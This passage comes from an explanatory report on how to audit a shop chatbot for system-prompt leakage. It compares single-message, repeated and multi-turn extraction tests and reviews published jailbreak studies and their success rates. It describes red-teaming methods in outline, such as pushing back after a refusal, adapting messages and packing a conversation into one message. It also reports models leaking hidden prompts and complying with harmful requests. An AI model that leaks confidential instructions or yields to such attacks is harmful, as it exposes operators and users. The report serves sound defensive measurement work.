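The figure of 18.5 per cent applies when each of the five messages is a new random draw from the list. A customer who sends the same request five times will usually do worse, and how much worse depends on the within-prompt correlation. In each row below, the average leak rate is 4 per cent:

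| How the leak probabilities vary across prompts | Chance of a leak in five tries of one prompt |
|---|---|
| Every prompt leaks 4% of the time | 18.5% |
| Beta distribution, correlation 0.3 | 11.6% |
| 8% of prompts leak half the time, the rest never | 7.75% |
| 4% of prompts always leak, the rest never | 4% |

Whether 18 per cent is a high leak rate for a conversation depends on what it is compared with. At a correlation of 0.3, the conversation leaks more often than one request sent five times (11.6 per cent), but not more often than five different requests (18.5 per cent). The auditor should state which comparison they are making. Running the five separate messages is also better than calculating their result from the 4 per cent single-turn rate, because the calculation needs a correlation that the auditor rarely knows.

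### One try and the best of several

Security papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful. Its meaning depends on what counts as one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines these rates for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out that most published rates are actually shares of goals reached, and that papers differ in how many tries each goal gets.

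They set two conditions for comparing two rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be ones it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each rate measure its own quantity accurately. Their example of an incoherent comparison is calling a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. A larger trial would not fix this. Comparing leaks per message with leaks per conversation is the same mistake.

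In a well-known jailbreak study, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for a rival method on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Their method drew 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the rival method drew only one. If each reply has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98 per cent.

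Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repeated sampling achieves by itself. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings that varied in randomness. The one-shot rate, the chance that a single reply succeeds, stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, the share of requests for which at least one reply succeeded, rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a little, so the average barely changed while the small chances added up over 49 tries.

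Chouldechova and colleagues also took the 160 plain requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 model, at a very high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. In the original comparison, the plain requests had succeeded 31 per cent of the time with a single try each. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88 per cent with about 50 tries per request, and most of the others were below 60. The new test could not use the same judge as the original, so 83 and 88 are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the apparent advantage of the sophisticated methods seems to have come from the extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-several rate for a new method first show that it beats resending the plain request the same number of times.

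The same baseline works for leaks, but the auditor should resample at the live service's temperature, since the shop's customers can't change it.

### A comparison with equal numbers of messages

A fair comparison needs several versions of the same test. In the table, the auditor starts from a script of five extraction requests. The leak rates are invented:

| Version | Chats | Messages | Leak rate |
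|---|---|---|---|
| One message from the script | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| All five messages, each in a fresh chat | 5 | 5 | 15% |
| All five messages in one conversation | 1 | 5 | 21% |
| Five messages in one conversation, each written after reading the last reply | 1 | 5 | 30% |
| The content of all five messages packed into one | 1 | 1 | 12% |

For the versions with five messages, a leak in any of the replies counts, and so does a disclosure spread over several of them.

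Going from one message to five fresh chats adds 11 percentage points because the tester gets more attempts. Sending the same messages as a scripted conversation adds six more. Only the history differs, so the six points come from context. Letting the tester adapt each message adds another nine. An auditor who had run only the first and fourth versions would have seen a rise from 4 to 30 per cent and might have credited all 26 points to the tester's skill in conversation.

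The packed message tests whether multiple turns are necessary. Its 12 per cent success rate is three times that of an ordinary single message but well below that of the scripted conversation. If it had matched the conversation, the shop could have covered this risk with cheaper single-turn tests.

Sending each message in a new chat works as a control only if each message makes sense alone. A message such as "and the other one?" means nothing in a new chat, so the bot can't leak in reply, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the difference to context. Khaderi and colleagues achieved the same control within one conversation by clearing the model's history before each message. An outside auditor can't clear the history of a live service but can open a new chat.

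A customer can also adapt across separate chats, by reading a refusal and trying different wording in a new chat. Nayan and colleagues describe this kind of revision as an advantage of multi-turn attacks on system prompts, though they add that a direct request may succeed in one turn. Adding a version of the test with five adapted messages, each sent in a new chat, would show whether adaptation depends on the bot having access to the earlier turns.

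The auditor has to count every message the bot receives, including those that don't appear in the final transcript. Some automated testers delete a refused message and try again from the same point, so a five-turn transcript may have taken 20 messages to produce. The fair comparison is then with 20 single-turn chats.

### Testing a difference when leaks are rare

Suppose the auditor runs 50 sets of five fresh chats and 50 conversations, and finds no leak in the first group and three in the second. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce such a split. If the two versions were equally risky, the three leaks could be any three of the 100 tests. The chance that all three fall among the 50 conversations is

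C(50, 3) / C(100, 3) = 19,600 / 161,700 = 12.1 per cent,

and the chance that all three fall in the same group, whichever it is, is 24 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with no difference. With five leaks against none, the two-sided p-value is 5.6 per cent, and with six it is 2.7 per cent, so the auditor needs at least six to reach the usual 5 per cent level.

Pairing can help. If the auditor runs the same 50 scripts both ways, each script gives a pair of outcomes:

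| | Leak in the conversation | No leak in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Leak in the fresh chats** | 4 | 2 |
| **No leak in the fresh chats** | 10 | 34 |

As in the comparison between languages, the test uses only the 12 scripts whose outcomes differed between the two versions. If the versions were equally risky, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur 3.9 per cent of the time. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 14 leaks in 50 with 6 in 50 using Fisher's test would give 7.8 per cent. The paired test gives a smaller p-value because it accounts for some scripts being more likely to cause leaks than others, as shown by the four that leaked in both versions and the 34 that leaked in neither. The unpaired test treats this variation as noise.

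Detecting a modest difference in leakage rates takes many tests. Without pairing, an auditor needs about 215 sets in each group, or 2,150 messages in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 18.5 per cent from one of 30 per cent. An audit with a few dozen conversations can detect only large effects of context or adaptation.

The detector's errors can also make equal failure rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail 50 per cent of the time and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. If the judge's errors on one system are mostly missed failures and on the other mostly false alarms, the measured rates can be 46 and 60 per cent. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and each method of attack.

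The number of times the detector is run also affects the comparison of leak rates. Suppose a bot never leaks and the detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies, so the auditor measures a leak rate of 2 per cent for single messages. If the auditor runs the detector separately on each of five replies, at least one false flag will appear in 9.6 per cent of sets, and the bot will seem nearly five times as leaky over five messages. If the auditor instead runs the detector once on each whole conversation but separately on each fresh chat, its false flags will make conversations look safer than fresh chats. Having a person check every flag removes the false ones but doesn't catch missed leaks.

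### The shop's two zeros

The shop's upper bounds are 0.99 per cent for single messages and 5.8 per cent for five-turn conversations. The auditor found no leaks in either, and the bounds differ because there were 300 single-message tests and only 50 five-turn tests. The sixfold difference is therefore not evidence that the bot is safer against single messages.

On the scale of five independent messages, the single-message bound becomes

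1 − (1 − 0.0099)⁵ = 4.9 per cent.

Another way to get this number is to group the 300 messages into 60 sets of five. Sixty clean sets give a bound of 4.9 per cent and 50 clean conversations give 5.8, so the remaining gap comes from having 60 tests instead of 50. Picking a request at random from the list and sending it five times is no more likely to cause a leak than sending five independently chosen requests, so the 4.9 per cent bound also covers a customer who does that. It doesn't cover a customer who adapts each request to the last refusal.

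The results don't show that the two rates are equal either. The upper bounds, each at 97.5 per cent confidence, are 1.2 per cent for the single-message leak rate and 7.1 per cent for the conversation-level rate. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the conversation-level rate is between 1.2 points below the single-message rate and 7.1 points above it. A bot that never leaked on single messages and leaked in one conversation in 20 would fit these results.

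### Prompt leakage over two turns in 2024

*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figures on multi-turn prompt leakage. The study tested ten models, seven commercial and three open, as question-answering assistants in four domains (news, finance, law and medicine), with 200 questions in each. The hidden text contained task instructions and two short documents relevant to the question. The first message asked the question and also asked for the hidden text. The second disputed the model's first reply and repeated the request. A reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L recall, the word-overlap measure, was at least 0.9 against either the instructions or the documents.

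On average, 17.7 per cent of first replies leaked and 86.2 per cent of second replies did. Two independent tries at 17.7 per cent would give at most 32.3 per cent, so extra attempts explain less than 15 of the 68 points. The picture varies between models:

| Model | First reply | Two independent tries would give | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 19.8% | 35.7% | 69.9% |
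| Llama 2 13B | 22.6% | 40.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 28.7% | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Average of all ten models | 17.7% | 32.3% | 86.2% |

The rates are for the replies at each turn, not running totals for whole conversations. On medical questions, Gemini leaked in 29 per cent of first replies but only 3 per cent of second ones, and a running total cannot fall. In each domain, the share of conversations with a leak in either reply must be at least as high as the larger of the two rates. For Gemini, that gives at least 51 per cent, barely more than two independent tries would produce. For GPT-4, repetition cannot explain the increase.

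The second message was worded differently from the first, so the increase mixes context with wording. Agarwal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, on 50 questions per domain, that partly separates them:

| First message | Second message | First reply leaked | Second reply leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Challenge only | not tested | 21.0% |
| Question only | Challenge and request | not tested | 57.5% |
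| Question and request | Request only | 17.3% | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Challenge and request | 17.5% | 86.5% |

The second and fourth rows use the same second message and differ only in whether the conversation already contains an extraction request and the model's answer to it. The 29-point gap between them is therefore an effect of context. The wording of the second message also has a large effect. That message worked 57.5 per cent of the time even when it was the first extraction request in the chat, over three times the rate for a request attached to the opening question.

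This changes the fair baseline. If the two messages succeeded independently, at 17.5 and 57.5 per cent, at least one would work about 65 per cent of the time. The conversation succeeded at least 86.5 per cent of the time, so it still did better, but by about 21 points instead of the 54-point gap between 86.2 and 32.3 per cent. The 65 per cent is only an estimate, because Agarwal and colleagues never opened a fresh chat with the second message.

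Their detector probably makes the increase look smaller than it was. When they checked 200 replies by hand, it had caught every leak at both turns, but only 64 per cent of its flags on first replies were real leaks, against 96 per cent on second replies. Applying those shares to the averages gives true rates of about 11 and 83 per cent. (They write that the low precision probably leads them to underestimate leakage, but a detector that misses nothing and raises false alarms does the opposite.)

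These models date from March 2024, and the main results are for assistants with no defence, whereas the shop's bot has a confidentiality instruction. When Agarwal and colleagues added one, the commercial models' leak rate on the second reply fell from 82.2 to 32.0 per cent, while the open models' rate rose slightly. With all the study's prompt-based and filtering defences in place, the commercial models leaked in none of the first replies and 5.3 per cent of the second. The open models' rates were 3.8 and 59.8 per cent. So a bot can pass a single-turn audit and still leak when a customer pushes back once. Converting results for single messages into results for sets of five would not reveal this.

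### Search budgets in jailbreak benchmarks

Most recent work on matching single-turn and multi-turn tests measures jailbreaks. Its rates say nothing directly about system-prompt leaks, but its designs carry over.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran five published multi-turn methods on the same 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The generous budget followed each method's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The tight one allowed at most ten, with no restarts. They also scored the generous runs twice, once with each method's own judge and once counting a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5, a 2025 model:

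| Method | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | At most 10, own judge | Up to 50, three judges | At most 10, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo is last in the first column and second in the final one. If an audit had compared two such methods by their published rates, it would have measured how much each had searched and how lenient its judge was. In another experiment, repeating one fixed strategy with random variation eventually did about as well as trying a pool of different prewritten strategies. Resampling is therefore a strong baseline for whole conversations as well as for single messages.

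*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of conversations that succeed within one, five and ten trials, which shows what the extra trials add. Its comparison with single-turn requests is less even, because each side gets one trial but a conversation has between two and six messages. The advantage of conversations grows with their length, and if a success at any turn counts, extra messages alone would have that effect. For example, if each message had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a conversation of two messages would succeed 9.8 per cent of the time and one of six messages 26.5 per cent. The conversations also had an advantage because the process that built the collection kept those that had already worked on several models.

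### Conversations against resampled single messages

Some large multi-turn effects disappear when single-turn attacks get the same number of attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025), a study of an automated jailbreak tester, reports success on 35 per cent of requests in one turn and 86 per cent within five, and attributes the improvement to adaptation. Five independent tries at 35 per cent would succeed 88 per cent of the time. Adaptation may still have helped, because retries of one request are rarely independent. At a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, five retries would succeed 71 per cent of the time, 15 points below the adaptive conversations. The study would have needed to resample the single-turn requests to tell these cases apart.

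*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, an influential 2024 paper, found that people succeeded in over 70 per cent of cases against defences that had held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. The comparison changed both the attacker, from software to people, and the format, from single messages to conversations. According to *MultiBreak*, these conversations run from 2 to 34 turns. Thirteen independent tries, each with a 9 per cent chance of success, would also succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence that single-turn tests had overstated how well the defences worked, but it can't show whether context, adaptation or persistence was responsible.

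A conversation can even be less likely to cause a leak than the same number of separate tries. *Loose Lips* (2026) studied AI agents that hold private information while talking to other agents. For almost every model, the leak rate per turn was highest in the first one or two turns and then fell. The steepest increase between one-turn and six-turn conversations was in a small reasoning model, from about 1.6 to 4.9 per cent. Six independent tries at 1.6 per cent would give 9.2 per cent. The agents were not necessarily asking for the private information again at each turn, so this is a weak test of persistent questioning, but it shows that leaks need not rise in proportion to the number of turns.

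*M2S* (2025) is also a real example of the packed-message control. It took multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and rewrote each conversation as a single structured message. According to its abstract, these messages succeeded between 70.6 and 95.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points with less than half the text. So a conversation's content can work without the model going through the separate turns. However, people had found that content by talking to models and adapting to their replies, and the single messages benefited from that work. The easiest way for an auditor to use this finding is to turn every conversation that has caused a leak into a packed message and add it to the single-turn tests.

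On the other side, *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* studies disclosure rather than jailbreaks. It tested agents with strict privacy instructions using an automated questioner that revises its approach over many turns, and it reports risks that existing single-turn defences did not stop. Its abstract gives no rates, so it supports the claim that conversations find different leaks but does not show how many more they find. The 29-point effect of context in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is stronger evidence, though it comes from old models.

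The most balanced comparison is in He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*. They gave multi-turn methods at most five turns and one attempt, and set up the single-turn methods to use a comparable number of calls to the target model. Averaged over three open models and three sets of harmful requests, the best single-turn method succeeded 40.9 per cent of the time, while three multi-turn methods that follow a planned procedure managed between 21.7 and 36.6 per cent. (The multi-turn attacker that He and colleagues trained themselves did better than any of these.)

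The averages hide the fact that the more successful type of attack differed between models. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the best single-turn method succeeded on 71 per cent of requests. Crescendo was the best of the three planned multi-turn methods, at 56 per cent, and ActorAttack reached 37. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the single-turn method fell to 4 per cent and Crescendo to 8, while ActorAttack stayed at 35. An auditor who had tested only one of these models would have concluded that the type of attack that worked better on the other was unnecessary.

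They also removed one earlier turn at a time from successful conversations and had the target model answer the final message again. The attack still worked in 52.9 per cent of cases, so the missing turn had not been needed. The other 47.1 per cent probably overestimates the share of turns that mattered, because if replies vary at random, some of the successful attacks would have failed on a second try even with the whole conversation intact. Regenerating the final reply several times with nothing removed would measure how often this happens.

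The answer differs between models, so the shop can't take it from a benchmark. The shop already has 50 scripted conversations, and sending the same messages in fresh chats would take another 250 messages. If the bot leaked in neither version, the auditor still couldn't estimate the effect of context, but the two bounds would come from the same scripts and the same number of messages.
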